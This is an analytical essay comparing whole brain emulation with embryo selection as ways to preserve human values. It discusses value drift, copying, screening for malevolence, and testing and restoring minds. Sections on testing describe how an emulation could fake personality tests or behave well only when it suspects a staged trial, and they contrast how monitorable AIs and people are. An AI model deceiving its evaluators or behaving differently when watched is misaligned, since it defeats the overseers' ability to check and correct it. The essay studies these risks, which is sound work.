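*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism's managers would save an emulation when it was rested and alert, copy that state for each new job, and delete the copy before it tired. They could also try a different training method on each of a million copies, keep the best performer as a template, and delete the rest. Groups whose members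 accepted deletion could use these methods freely, and would outcompete groups whose members tried to escape.

The same procedure would prevent drift. Managers could test a saved state thoroughly, then replace every working copy with a fresh one before its experiences changed its loyalties. The workforce's values could stay fixed for as long as the managers kept the file.

This kind of stability has serious drawbacks. A copy that restarts every morning can't learn from having hurt a patient, come to love a new colleague, or discover that a principle was wrong. If the original held a prejudice, every copy would hold it forever. The group could also become alarmingly willing to lose members. Shulman imagines a nuclear war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90% of its members. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the dead from saved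 files and might consider the loss routine.

*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply, doubts that such groups would grow very large. He argues that values tend to be more unified within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that specialise in different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind. Contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits without devotion to the group. History supports Hanson on scale, but no army or company could reset its members to an earlier mental state, so these precedents may not apply to emulations.

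### Editing oneself

An emulation could try to become more intelligent by changing its own software. But nobody has a theory of how a brain stores its values, so nobody can check that an edit has left them unchanged. Programmers would have to either change almost nothing or accept some drift. A much more intelligent version might eventually understand its own values well enough to protect them, but it would be protecting the values it had by then, including any changes made by earlier edits.

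The errors wouldn't tend to correct themselves either. If an edit makes Maria's emulation slightly less compassionate, the emulation has slightly less reason to want the compassion back. If $n$ edits each move a trait by $s$, the typical total shift is $s\sqrt{n}$ when their directions are random and $sn$ when they all go the same way. A hundred edits of 0.05 SD each would move compassion by about 0.5 SD if their directions were random, and by 5 SD if they all went the same way. Edits that all reduce compassion are plausible if engineers keep whichever edits improve performance at work and those edits also tend to reduce compassion.

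This argument shows that no one could certify an edit as harmless, but some edits might still be harmless. Education, for example, makes people more capable, and they usually still love the same family. An emulation could also spend subjective years studying each change before making another, or gain ability without editing its brain. The 2025 essay suggests that it write ordinary software tools whose workings it understands, although the writer doubts that tools alone would keep it competitive with other AI.

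Edits to motivation are riskier than edits to memory or speed. Koene (2011), who argues for brain emulation in *Embracing competitive developments*, expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward systems to get more reward. He warns that a mind with no fixed purpose rooted in its drives can become nihilistic. An emulation could reach that point through a series of sensible steps. Maria's emulation might turn down its grief after a death, then its boredom with paperwork, then its guilt about neglected friends, and each edit would make the next one feel less serious.

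### Does power change people or reveal them?

A fast emulation with thousands of loyal copies could have more power than any human ruler. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of AI and uploads, argues that even a flawless emulation shouldn't be trusted with that power. A mind can have human desires without wanting what is good for other humans, and very few autocrats have served their citizens well. The essay argues that a virtual palace wouldn't satisfy a virtual dictator, because dictators also want security, admiration and control over other people, and seldom dare to retire after making so many enemies.

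Autocrats may be a biased sample, a limitation acknowledged briefly in the essay. People who fight their way to absolute power were probably unusual beforehand, so we can't tell from their record whether power changed them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving some volunteers power at random, but an afternoon in a laboratory with a few dollars at stake is a poor approximation of ruling a country.

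If power only reveals what a person always wanted, a secretly ruthless man who seizes control after being emulated has kept his values, and the mistake was choosing him. If power changes people, careful selection would not be enough, because a sincerely kind candidate could pass every test and still be corrupted later.

Supporters of emulation can reply that an adult has a record of behaviour and a newborn doesn't, which is a real advantage over genetic enhancement. Maria's friends, patients and former employers can describe how she has behaved over decades. But throughout that time she could have lost her job or gone to prison, so her record is weak evidence of how she would act if no one could stop her. Hanson suggests a partial substitute for those deterrents, in which emulations might agree to enter simulations that they couldn't tell from reality. Any emulation offered a remarkable opportunity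 would then suspect a test and behave, but this would only restrain a bad emulation, not improve its values.

A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* fears that owners of private servers could do whatever they like to the emulated people on them, undetected. Unlike human populations, these people could not rebel. Years of such treatment would presumably damage a person's trust and kindness at least as badly as solitary confinement does. The writer replies that early emulations could help shape the laws before this happened, and that many emulations could restrain the few who turned out to be dangerous.

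### Which pressures could an emulation avoid?

Only the loss of the body comes from emulation itself. The other pressures depend on how people use the technology, and each has a remedy with drawbacks.

| Pressure | Source | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bodily signals | Emulation itself | A simulated body with working hormones | More research and computing |
| Isolation | How people run it | Companions at the same speed | Hardware for each companion |
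| Centuries of experience | How people run it | Ordinary human speed | Most of the extra output |
| Selection among copies | The market | Limits on copying | Fewer workers |
| Drift through editing | Choices by owners or the emulation | A ban on editing the brain | Slower gains in ability |
| Power | Law and politics | Many emulations with equal rights | Enforcement |

The remedies are hardest to keep when others can profit by refusing them. Shulman argues that if economies double every few weeks, a country with strict rules could fall behind one without them within months, and might then drop its rules. He also expects competition to force the spread of edits that raise output but risk causing insanity or altered values. For similar reasons, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with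 Shulman.

Another commenter on the 2025 essay compares a company that employs only faithful human emulations with one that builds minds that no longer resemble people and can hold a million items in working memory. The commenter thinks the first company could win if governments banned reckless modifications, or if emulations found safe ways to improve themselves. Without such rules, Maria's emulation could keep its body, its friends and its ordinary speed, but it would compete for work with copies that finish a year's work in a morning.

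## Whose values does each route carry forward?

An emulation would start with everything the original person cares about, including their politics and personal grudges, while an enhanced child starts with no opinions. Each person who influences the choice of embryo has only a little control over the opinions the child later forms.

### Who has a say in an enhanced child

Parents make the final choice, but companies decide which traits to score. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that Orchid Health calculates only health risks. Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics also scores hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Orchid advertises scores for 12 polygenic conditions and presents the short list as a mark of quality. NPR mentions no score for kindness or honesty, so a couple who most want a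 kind child may end up choosing by IQ or disease risk because those are the scores they have.

Governments can shorten the menu or ban it. Singapore's regulations don't currently permit polygenic embryo screening, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*.

GWAS volunteers also have an influence, probably without knowing it. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that most of these studies used European populations, and that the resulting scores are noisier for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry. If a score's correlation with IQ dropped by half (an invented figure) in some group, from 0.45 to about 0.23, parents in that group who picked the best of ten embryos would gain about 3.5 IQ points instead of 7. Their children would probably also get less of any side effect on temperament, so selection would change some populations more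 than others.

Scores also depend on the period they come from. Porneso imagines a score for educational achievement based on women in the 16th century, which would predict nothing about women today. A score for kindness would have a milder version of this problem. If researchers built one from questionnaires from around 2020, parents using it in 2060 would be selecting for what people considered good manners 40 years earlier.

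Few people use the technology so far. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born as a result. Screening can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. One customer, a tax accountant in Las Vegas, mainly wanted to spare his children his own type 1 diabetes. Another, a 30-year-old in British Columbia, was thinking of Alzheimer's disease, but he and his wife also wanted the smartest children possible. Neither mentioned character, but two people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't represent hundreds of customers.

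Lower prices would attract more parents, but some groups more than others. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes a survey that asked 6,823 Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and that screening was free and safe. 38% said they would probably use it to select for educational attainment. People under 35 and people with more education were more willing to do so.

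### What parents say they would select

Parents could influence values much more directly if they selected for moral traits. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans about antisocial behaviour as well as intelligence and disease. One group of 735 said which traits they would test embryos for. Another 732 were given information about embryos' traits without asking for it and chose between pairs of embryos. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports the results.

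| Trait | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of picking an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Many people were reluctant to ask about antisocial behaviour, but those who had the information used it almost as much as information about heart disease. A sample of 623 people in China showed the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps. Companies can therefore strongly influence parents' decisions by choosing which traits to report. If a clinic added antisocial behaviour to its standard report, many parents who would never have requested that score would act on it.

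The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented every trait in the same clean format, which made the predictions for behaviour look far better than they are. The wording probably raised the numbers too, because the questions asked about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behaviour. Earlier surveys that asked about choosing high IQ and good behaviour found less support. In one representative American survey in the review, 72% to 77% approved of selecting embryos for health, but only 30% to 36% approved of selecting for traits. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that people who saw a list of concerns at the start of the survey approved less often and were more often unsure.

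### Why parents can't fix one child's character

With today's polygenic scores, choosing the embryo with the highest predicted agreeableness out of ten would raise the trait by about 0.11 SD. Siblings differ so much for other reasons that the chosen child would have only about a 53% chance of being more agreeable than a randomly picked brother or sister, compared with 50% if the parents had chosen an embryo at random.

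A government could count on that 0.11 SD rise even though no family could. If a million couples made the same choice, their children's average would almost certainly rise by that much, and about 5,300 fewer of the children would be more than 2 SDs below today's average.

tsvibt uses an imaginary "obedience quotient" to argue that parents would have limited control even with much stronger methods. It works like IQ, with an average of 100. If parents raise their child's expected score to 130, he says, there is still a few percent chance of a child at 100 and more than a 0.1% chance of one at 85. Taking these as "100 or below" and "85 or below", his figures are right if the possible outcomes have an SD of 15 points around 130. The two scores are then 2 and 3 SDs below the expected value, which gives 2.3% and 0.13%.

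But 15 points is the spread of the whole population, so he is assuming that the parents' choice removes none of the uncertainty. If a genetic score has a correlation of $r$ with obedience, and the child's score is $s$ SDs above average, then

$$\text{expected obedience}=100+15\,r\,s,\qquad \text{spread}=15\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

A weak score leaves nearly all the uncertainty in place, as tsvibt assumes, but parents could then reach an expected 130 only with an absurdly extreme genome. A strong score makes 130 easier to reach and narrows the range of outcomes.

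| Differences in obedience that the score explains | Score needed for an expected 130 | Spread | Chance of 100 or below | Chance of 85 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (like agreeableness today) | 20 SDs above average | 14.9 points | 2.2% | 1 in 780 |
| 10% | 6.3 SDs | 14.2 points | 1.8% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 40% (every genetic influence, if heritability is 0.4) | 3.2 SDs | 11.6 points | 0.5% | 1 in 19,000 |

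So tsvibt somewhat understates the control that parents would have if geneticists ever understood obedience well, but his main point still holds. Even in the last row, about one child in five would be below 120. No choice of genes could narrow the range further, because the remaining differences aren't genetic.

Being obedient also doesn't commit a person to anything in particular. A very obedient daughter of strict Catholics might obey her parents at ten, her friends at fifteen and a sect leader at twenty-five.

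### Should parents choose character at all?

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, the senior researcher on the embryo survey, proposed the principle of procreative beneficence in 2001. It holds that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, based on the available information. Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder later proposed procreative altruism, which gives parents a moral reason to choose the child they expect to improve other people's wellbeing the most, or harm it the least.

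Suppose one embryo will probably grow into a charming, ruthless man who enjoys his success, and another into a generous man who worries a lot. Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence may favour the first, and procreative altruism the second. If everyone followed only procreative beneficence, concern for others could decline even if no parent wanted it to. But procreative altruism depends on who decides what benefits other people, and a government might decide that obedient citizens benefit them.

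Neither principle requires parents to reproduce their own values, but parents draw on those values when they interpret words such as "best". A devout couple, for example, will probably think that the best life includes faith.

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas objects to building one person's intentions into another. Adults can look back on their upbringing, argue with it and make their lives their own. Habermas thinks they can't do this with a genome somebody else chose, so the child never becomes fully the parent's equal. Unlike genes inherited by chance, which nobody can argue with either, chosen genes come with a parent's expectations. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR that parents might say to a struggling child, "We paid for you to be smart." He calls the parents' control an illusion and worries that they will blame the child when the selection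 fails. The harm Habermas fears could therefore happen even if the selection had no effect on the child's mind.

People who support selecting for intelligence disagree about selecting for personality. An online critic of tsvibt's views imagines two versions of a girl called Sally, both with enhanced abilities. The first Sally's parents also select for conformity and social anxiety so that she will carry on the family's conservative traditions, while the second Sally's parents leave her personality to chance. Almost any Sally would be grateful for better abilities, because they help with whatever she turns out to want. The critic thinks the second Sally would be outraged to learn how the first one's personality was selected, because that selection gave someone like her no fair chance to exist. The critic worries most about genetic selection for conformity followed by indoctrination, and wants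 society to ban research on the genetics of such traits.

tsvibt replies that parents already try to make their children kind and brave, and that leaving genes to chance isn't neutral, because evolution had its own pressures and they weren't kind ones. He agrees that clinics shouldn't offer obedience, though he doubts that they could. As the argument continues, the two move closer together. The critic accepts selection for kindness, wisdom and bravery, which help people with almost any values, and tsvibt agrees that parents shouldn't micromanage what their children prefer. The line they arrive at is sensible, but it is hard to draw in practice. A tendency to conform is a personality trait, yet it would change which religion and politics a child ended up with.

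The critic at first also feared whole dynasties of near-clones with the same outlook, but later decided that this was very unlikely. Ordinary reproduction would dilute the trait. If parents gave a son a genetic shift of 2 SDs toward conformity, and he and his descendants had children with people of average conformity, the shift would shrink to 1 SD in his children and 0.5 SD in his grandchildren. It would last longer if conformists married each other. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes embryo editing as tightening a feedback loop between culture and biological evolution. A community that married within itself while editing for conformity would be a clear example.

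tsvibt proposes legal limits in *The principle of genomic liberty*, which would give parents a broad right to choose their children's genomes. The state could still ban choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as guilt, love or empathy. It could also ban making a child so obedient that they couldn't say anything they hadn't been told to say, since such a child could never object. Extreme psychopathy is another exception. tsvibt would let the law forbid a child who is one in a billion for disagreeableness and one in 600 for lack of conscientiousness, but not one who is one in 40 and one in six, because that profile might be common among creative geniuses. In SDs, the forbidden child is about 6 and 3 from the average and the permitted one about 2 and 1. Most of the difficult cases would fall between these two examples.

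### Selecting against cruelty

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on the worst extreme of human character, which they describe with four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had several of these traits strongly. If enhancement produces extraordinarily intelligent people, many of them will probably gain power, so Althaus and Baumann think it especially important that few of them are sadists or psychopaths.

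They don't advocate enhancement itself, and they warn against moving the average of any personality trait by more than one or two standard deviations. Too much trust, for example, makes people easy to exploit. Instead, parents might avoid only embryos whose scores for malevolent traits are above, say, the 99th percentile.

This rule would hardly change the average, as Althaus and Baumann say, but if the score predicts malevolence only weakly, the rule would hardly change the extremes either. If the score explained 1% of the differences between people in malevolence, the rule would prevent only about 1% of cases more than 3 SDs above average. If malevolence has a heritability of 0.4 and the score captured every genetic influence, the rule would prevent a little over a third of them. Most people who are extremely malevolent don't have extreme scores, because environment and chance also contributed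 to their malevolence.

Better scores would require much better data. Althaus and Baumann suggest that a company such as 23andMe could offer its customers tests of the four traits. But researchers would then be relying on self-reports, and manipulative people may not describe themselves honestly.

A regime could also use the proposal to oppress people, by labelling independence and rebellion "antisocial tendencies" and selecting against both. Because of this danger, Althaus and Baumann consider it premature to campaign publicly for such selection. The embryo survey supports their caution, since most of the Americans in it were willing to test for antisocial behaviour, and a government that controlled the definition might not need to force anybody.

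### Whose brain goes first?

An emulated judge would keep her snobbery along with her sense of justice. An engineer who tried to remove the snobbery would be editing a mind that nobody understands, so the main choice is whom to scan.

Nobody knows who would volunteer to be uploaded. If scanning destroys the brain, the first might be people who are dying or who paid to have their brains preserved after death. A healthy volunteer would have to believe that the emulation continued their life, or not mind that it didn't, and most people probably do neither. A project's founders and funders might choose to be scanned first. Employers would want emulations of productive workers. Each group is unusual in some way that affects its values.

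The first people scanned might then choose the next. In an online debate, a supporter of early emulation said that, if scanned, they wouldn't try to become sole ruler but would probably upload many "rationalists" in the second batch. Rationalists are members of an internet community interested in careful reasoning and AI. Many people would make a similar choice, because we tend to trust people who think like us. After two rounds, the emulated population could consist largely of people who think like whoever was scanned first.

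The supporter was debating Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI. Dai fears that emulated people might control the resources of whole stars or galaxies and do terrible things with them, or waste them because of a philosophical mistake. The supporter proposed choosing the first few batches of emulations for philosophical competence, so that no mistake becomes permanent. Dai agreed that this would help, but objected that people who are good at philosophy hold unusual views, so many others would oppose handing them the future. For example, Dai argued that philosophical competence correlates with atheism or causes it, so the first emulations would include far too many atheists.

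The organisers could set quotas, choosing the best philosophers among devout Muslims, Hindus and Catholics as well as among atheists. That would work if competence merely happens to be more common among atheists. But if competence leads people to atheism, some of the believers might lose their faith after a few subjective centuries of thought, which would again leave the people they were supposed to represent without a voice. Their loss of faith would be value drift only if, before the scan, they would have rejected the reasoning that changed their minds.

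Philosophical skill doesn't guarantee kindness either. Althaus and Baumann would screen candidates for malevolence, especially the first ones. They want tests that are hard to cheat, because intelligent malevolent people can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Former colleagues could describe the candidate, but a manipulative candidate might charm or bribe them. Brain scans might one day show whether someone takes pleasure in another person's pain. But researchers would have to develop such a test on known psychopaths, most of whom were diagnosed because they were impulsive enough to get caught. Patient, self-controlled psychopaths are more dangerous, and their scans might look different.

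Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people are malevolent and that a test catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of everyone else. If 1,000 candidates are typical of the public, 1 malevolent person and about 940 others pass, so the malevolent share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the chance to gain power attracts malevolent people, so that they make up 10% of candidates, 10 of them pass along with 855 others. The screened group would then be slightly more than 1% malevolent, about the same as the public.

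Althaus and Baumann also note that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that rejecting people for a trait they can't change, rather than for what they have done, may be unfair. The unfairness seems less serious here than in hiring for most jobs, because a project that needs ten people can still find them after turning away fifty good candidates, and nobody has a right to be among the first emulations. Political misuse is more worrying, because whoever controlled the test would control who could be copied. Screening also can't keep malevolence out permanently, since competition between emulations could bring it back.

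### Many new people or a few repeated ones

The number of different people matters because individual oddities partly cancel out. If organisers pick $k$ people at random and copy each equally often, the average of any trait among the copies will typically differ from humanity's average by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\ \text{SDs}$$

however many copies there are. That is 1 SD for a single person, 0.32 for ten and 0.03 for a thousand. Rare outlooks can disappear altogether. If 1% of people are pacifists, there is about a 90% chance that ten random people include none, while a thousand almost certainly include some.

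If a lottery chose which people to upload, a thousand would be enough to represent humanity about as well as an opinion poll does. In Hanson's forecast, a market chooses the thousand instead, which biases the sample, and the sample's size doesn't correct that bias.

Enhanced children would come from a biased group of parents too, but they would inherit only part of the bias. Suppose both parents value achievement 1 SD more than average. Given the parent-child correlations in the German study by Kandler and colleagues, children of such couples would average only about 0.1 to 0.4 SDs above the mean, while an emulation of either parent would keep the full 1 SD. The children would also differ from one another, so a hundred thousand of them would include plenty who wanted a quiet life, whereas copies of one ambitious woman would all be ambitious at first.

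Mistakes in choosing whom to enhance or emulate also have different consequences. If one of ten million enhanced people were a sadist, the others could restrain him. But if one of ten emulated people were a sadist and all ten were copied equally, a tenth of the emulated population would be sadists who understood and probably trusted each other. Copying even decent people could cause trouble in a democracy, because a thousand copies of one person, each with a vote, would give that person's politics a thousand votes. Lawmakers could limit the number of copies or make them share a vote, but they would have to do it before the copies outnumbered the other voters.

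## Could a change in values be noticed and undone?

Engineers could pause an emulation, copy it and compare it with the person it came from. Nobody can make that comparison for an enhanced child, because nobody can know what the same child would have been like without the enhancement. In theory, errors in an emulation are therefore much easier to find and reverse. In practice, that advantage depends on whether a test can tell a changed value from a chance result, and on what it is right to do to someone whose values have changed.

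### Testing an emulation

If engineers restart an emulation from the same saved state, with the same inputs and random numbers, it will behave identically. They can then change one component and know that any difference in behaviour came from that change. tsvibt considers this one of the attractions of emulation.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) suggests comparing versions in this way to check the simulation method. For example, the software advances in small time steps, and steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in unison when real ones wouldn't. If halving the step made an emulated father more patient, the longer step had been distorting his character.

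Shulman suggests putting copies of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while watching the software directly. For example, one copy might find an unguarded bank account. Engineers could then repeat the scene with a fresh copy that remembered nothing of the first attempt.

Engineers could record every simulated neuron in an uploaded mind without the mind noticing, but researchers don't yet have a general way to decode what such activity means. They might see that a pattern had changed since last year without knowing whether it reflected a new moral outlook or a new hobby.

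For now, anyone checking an upload's values would have to judge mostly by behaviour. Linssen and Koene want a large set of standard tests that compare the emulation with the original. A dyslexic person's emulation, for example, should also be dyslexic. Most of their examples test memory, language, planning or dexterity, and they mention social behaviour only briefly. They consider passing even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They expect uploading to change people's needs and goals, so they suggest testing straight after the upload. Faults found on the first day probably come from the copying, while those that appear a year later could also come from the emulation's new life.

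### How large a change would a test detect?

The study that followed medical students for six years provides a rough figure for the reliability of a personality questionnaire, meaning how consistent its results are. Errors in the questionnaire lower each correlation between earlier and later scores by the same factor. Multiplying the correlations for the two three-year periods includes that factor twice, and the correlation for all six years includes it once, so dividing leaves the reliability:

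$$\frac{0.68\times 0.69}{0.56}\approx 0.84$$

The typical error in one person's score is then $\sqrt{1-0.84}=0.4$ SD, and in the difference between two scores it is about 0.57 SD. A difference has to exceed about 1.1 SD before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If Maria, the imaginary doctor, and her emulation each took the test once, comparing their scores would miss about half of all losses as large as the 1.12 SD gap in concern for others that Carr and Mendez found in frontotemporal dementia.

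Repeating the test makes smaller changes detectable. If Maria took ten different versions before the scan and her emulation took ten afterwards, with independent errors, they could detect a change of about 0.35 SD.

Friends and relatives provide a separate check. People's ratings of their own personalities typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.6 with ratings by people who know them, partly because colleagues and spouses see different sides of a person. Someone who knew the person before and after a change can judge it better than those figures suggest, because they can compare the person with their former self. But Maria's husband would also know about the upload, and might blame it whenever she was irritable.

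A clever subject could fake the questionnaires. Test designers can include questions that expose inconsistent or exaggerated answers, as Linssen and Koene note, but somebody who has studied the test can avoid being caught. Faking would be especially easy for an emulation because it remembers what the original believed. An emulation of Maria that no longer cared about its patients could still answer every question as she would have.

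An emulation will find it harder to fake its values in a staged situation, provided it doesn't suspect that the situation is staged. Fresh copies of the emulation can't warn each other, but they all reason the same way, so a clue that makes one suspicious will probably make all of them suspicious.

### Judging people who grow up

Millidge thinks enhanced humans would be much harder to monitor than AIs. Developers can read an AI's written reasoning or decode some of its internal signals without disturbing it. Brain scanners can recover only crude traces of a person's thoughts, and people know when they are being scanned. He doubts that brain scans could expose a scheming person.

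He is right about the scanners, but the same is true of every judge and surgeon people already trust. We assess them by their conduct over years, with help from others who have dealt with them. That method sometimes fails with clever, patient people, and enhancement would produce more clever people.

Researchers could detect a shift in a group's average more easily than a fault in one person. By comparing about 200 enhanced adults with 200 unenhanced ones, they would probably notice a 0.29 SD fall in agreeableness, the largest fall that the observed correlations implied for a 3 SD gain in intelligence.

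Researchers checking whether genetic enhancement had changed people's values would have to wait about twenty years for the enhanced children to become adults. Children can answer simple questions about their values from about the age of seven, which would give some early warning. But political attitudes seem to settle only after people leave home, and researchers can't observe how someone handles power until that person has some.

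Millidge sees an advantage in society having 10 to 20 years to prepare after the first births. But the programme he imagines wouldn't make good use of that time, because at ten million births a year it would produce about 200 million people before the oldest turned 20. tsvibt would prefer gains of about 10 IQ points per generation, so that people could learn from each generation. A pause after the first few hundred births would serve the same purpose.

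### Restoring an earlier version

Developers who find a fault in an AI can return to a saved version, retrain it, or try different training on several copies. Millidge points out that nobody can do any of this to a person.

Gene editing wouldn't do much to undo a change in an enhanced adult's values either. According to tsvibt's overview, editing an adult's brain should raise intelligence less than editing an embryo would, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the brain's learning windows have passed, and many cells would not receive the edits. Doctors trying to reverse an embryo's edits twenty years later would face the same obstacles. Neuroscience might one day find a way to restore a brain to an earlier state, but Millidge notes that this would be essentially the same as uploading.

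Engineers could restore an emulation from an earlier saved copy. Suppose they had saved one copy a day for ten subjective years, about 3,650 in all. They could run the middle copy, test its values, and keep halving the range to find the first faulty day in about 12 tests. Real drift is usually gradual, though, so there may be no such day. Restoring a copy also can't correct an error in the original scan, because every saved file contains it. If the emulation's job caused the drift, the restored copy would probably drift again in the same job.

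Restoring an earlier version also erases everything the emulation has learned and its memories of everyone it has met since. Shulman notes that, on some views of personal identity, replacing an emulation with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. He cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers thought that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Few people would treat losing ten years as lightly as losing an evening. *Can software suffer?*, a publisher's summary of work by Anders Sandberg, lists as one of his open questions when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation.

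Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that standard safety methods, such as confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, could seriously wrong an emulation. In their example, an imaginary company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error. She goes through the equivalent of millions of years of disordered mental activity before she can think coherently, and then faces safety tests in a sealed virtual world. They want developers to wait until these problems are resolved, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

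Their argument weakens emulation's advantage in detecting a change in values as well as in reversing it. Each copy that engineers deceive with a staged situation may be a person, and so may each of the 12 copies they wake, question and switch off during the search.

Nobody could have asked Emma for consent, because she is a blend of many people, but Maria could agree before her scan to be tested and, if necessary, restored. Her emulation might later object, and by then its values might differ from Maria's. Even so, her consent would be a better justification than anyone could offer for forcibly altering an enhanced adult who never agreed to it. Millidge asks what society would do if 10% of a batch of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He lists execution, life imprisonment and brainwashing, and says this leads quickly to dystopia.

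The power to restore minds is dangerous in itself. Shulman describes a state that staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with regularly refreshed copies of one saved emulation. There might be one copy for each of the other residents. The state could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

### Would the next generation return to the average?

Enhancement might be reversible over generations. In *People who want genius superbabies*, the participant cbiddulph worries that once enhanced people exist, "we obviously can't just take them back". tsvibt replies that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme parents to have less extreme children, would remove most of the effects in one generation.

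cbiddulph answers with two scenarios. If the whole world were gaining 10 IQ points per generation, the enhanced children would want children like themselves. Their parents might ask them to let the grandchildren be normal, and they would refuse. If there were only a few thousand enhanced people, they might be too few to reshape society. But supporters hope that those same few thousand will make the critical difference in solving AI alignment, and people with that much influence would probably affect society's values too.

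Genetics also supports cbiddulph's argument. A genetic gain in intelligence, like the shift toward conformity, would halve each generation if enhanced people had children with ordinary partners, but two equally enhanced partners would pass on all of it. Regression to the mean wouldn't remove the gain, because it removes the part of a parent's trait that came from luck or circumstances, not genetic enhancement. So the return to average would be weakest in cbiddulph's first scenario, where nearly everyone's partner is also enhanced.

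Enhanced parents could choose to speed up the return by having clinics reverse recorded edits or select embryos in the opposite direction. *The principle of genomic liberty* would equally protect parents who wanted this and those who refused. Parents would probably be keen to remove a side effect such as migraines. Like an emulation that had edited away some of its compassion, they would probably be less keen to restore a lost concern for others.

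### Ten people or ten copies

Whether a mistake needs undoing depends partly on how many people share it. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that ten enhanced people each have an independent 5% chance of a harmful shift in values. The chance that six or more of them have it is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{10-k}\approx 0.000003$$

or about 3 in a million. If engineers instead scan one person, with a 5% chance of a harmful error, and copy the result ten times, there is a 5% chance that all ten have it.

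In each group of ten, an average of 0.5 members are affected. The chance that no one is harmed is 95% for the copies, compared with 60% for the enhanced people. The enhanced group's advantage is that harm is very unlikely to reach a majority of its members.

That advantage depends on the enhanced people's errors being independent, and using the same polygenic score for all of them would correlate those errors. Suppose that "harmful" means having less concern for others than 95% of people do today. The table uses the invented correlation of −0.2 between intelligence and concern for others from earlier, which lowers the average concern for others for all ten people.

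| Group of ten | Shift in average concern | Chance for each person | Chance that six or more are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced, no shared error | None | 5% | 3 in a million |
| Enhanced by 3 SDs, shared score | −0.49 SD | 12% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Enhanced by 7 SDs, shared score | −1.14 SD | 31% | 5% |
| One scan copied ten times | Depends on the error | 5% | 5% |

At 7 SDs, there is no longer a contrast between ten people and ten copies. Using different variants in each person, as the commenter who brought up the ten clones proposed, wouldn't help if high intelligence itself caused the change in values, or if all ten grew up in the same badly run programme.

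Scanning ten different people would make emulation safer only if the method were sound. Suppose each emulation's 5% risk comes from a 4% chance of a software fault that affects all ten and about a 1% chance of an error in that person's own scan. The chance that most of the ten are harmed is still about 4%. Having two teams work with separate microscopes and software would give better protection than having one team scan ten volunteers.

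Shared errors are at least easier to notice. If every emulation lost half a standard deviation in concern for others, a single questionnaire could not reliably detect the loss in any one of them, but comparing the average scores of ten emulations with those of their originals would show it clearly.

### Can other people contain the failures?

Enhanced people who turn out badly would not all need to be changed back if the others could contain them. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* would accept 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths for this reason, and adds that human psychopaths would also want AI to be safe, so they would have a reason to cooperate. AIs are easier to change and copy than people, so one careless AI project could harm everyone.

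This is a good answer to Millidge's demand that every enhanced person turn out well. No society has met that standard, and courts, employers and neighbours already restrain most people who turn out badly.

A change in values is harder to notice and undo if dangerous people rise to the top. Another participant worries that large organisations tend to put psychopaths in charge. tsvibt agrees that this is a significant risk and a very difficult unsolved problem, but guesses that having many more clever people would help in the long run. The number of dangerous people also matters. 1% of ten million births a year is 100,000 people, and just one of them with a biology laboratory might do enormous harm before anyone intervened.

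Restraint also depends on the majority still having the values it is supposed to protect. If a shared error made all enhanced people slightly colder, they could still lock up murderers, but they would be less likely to notice that they had all stopped visiting their grandparents.
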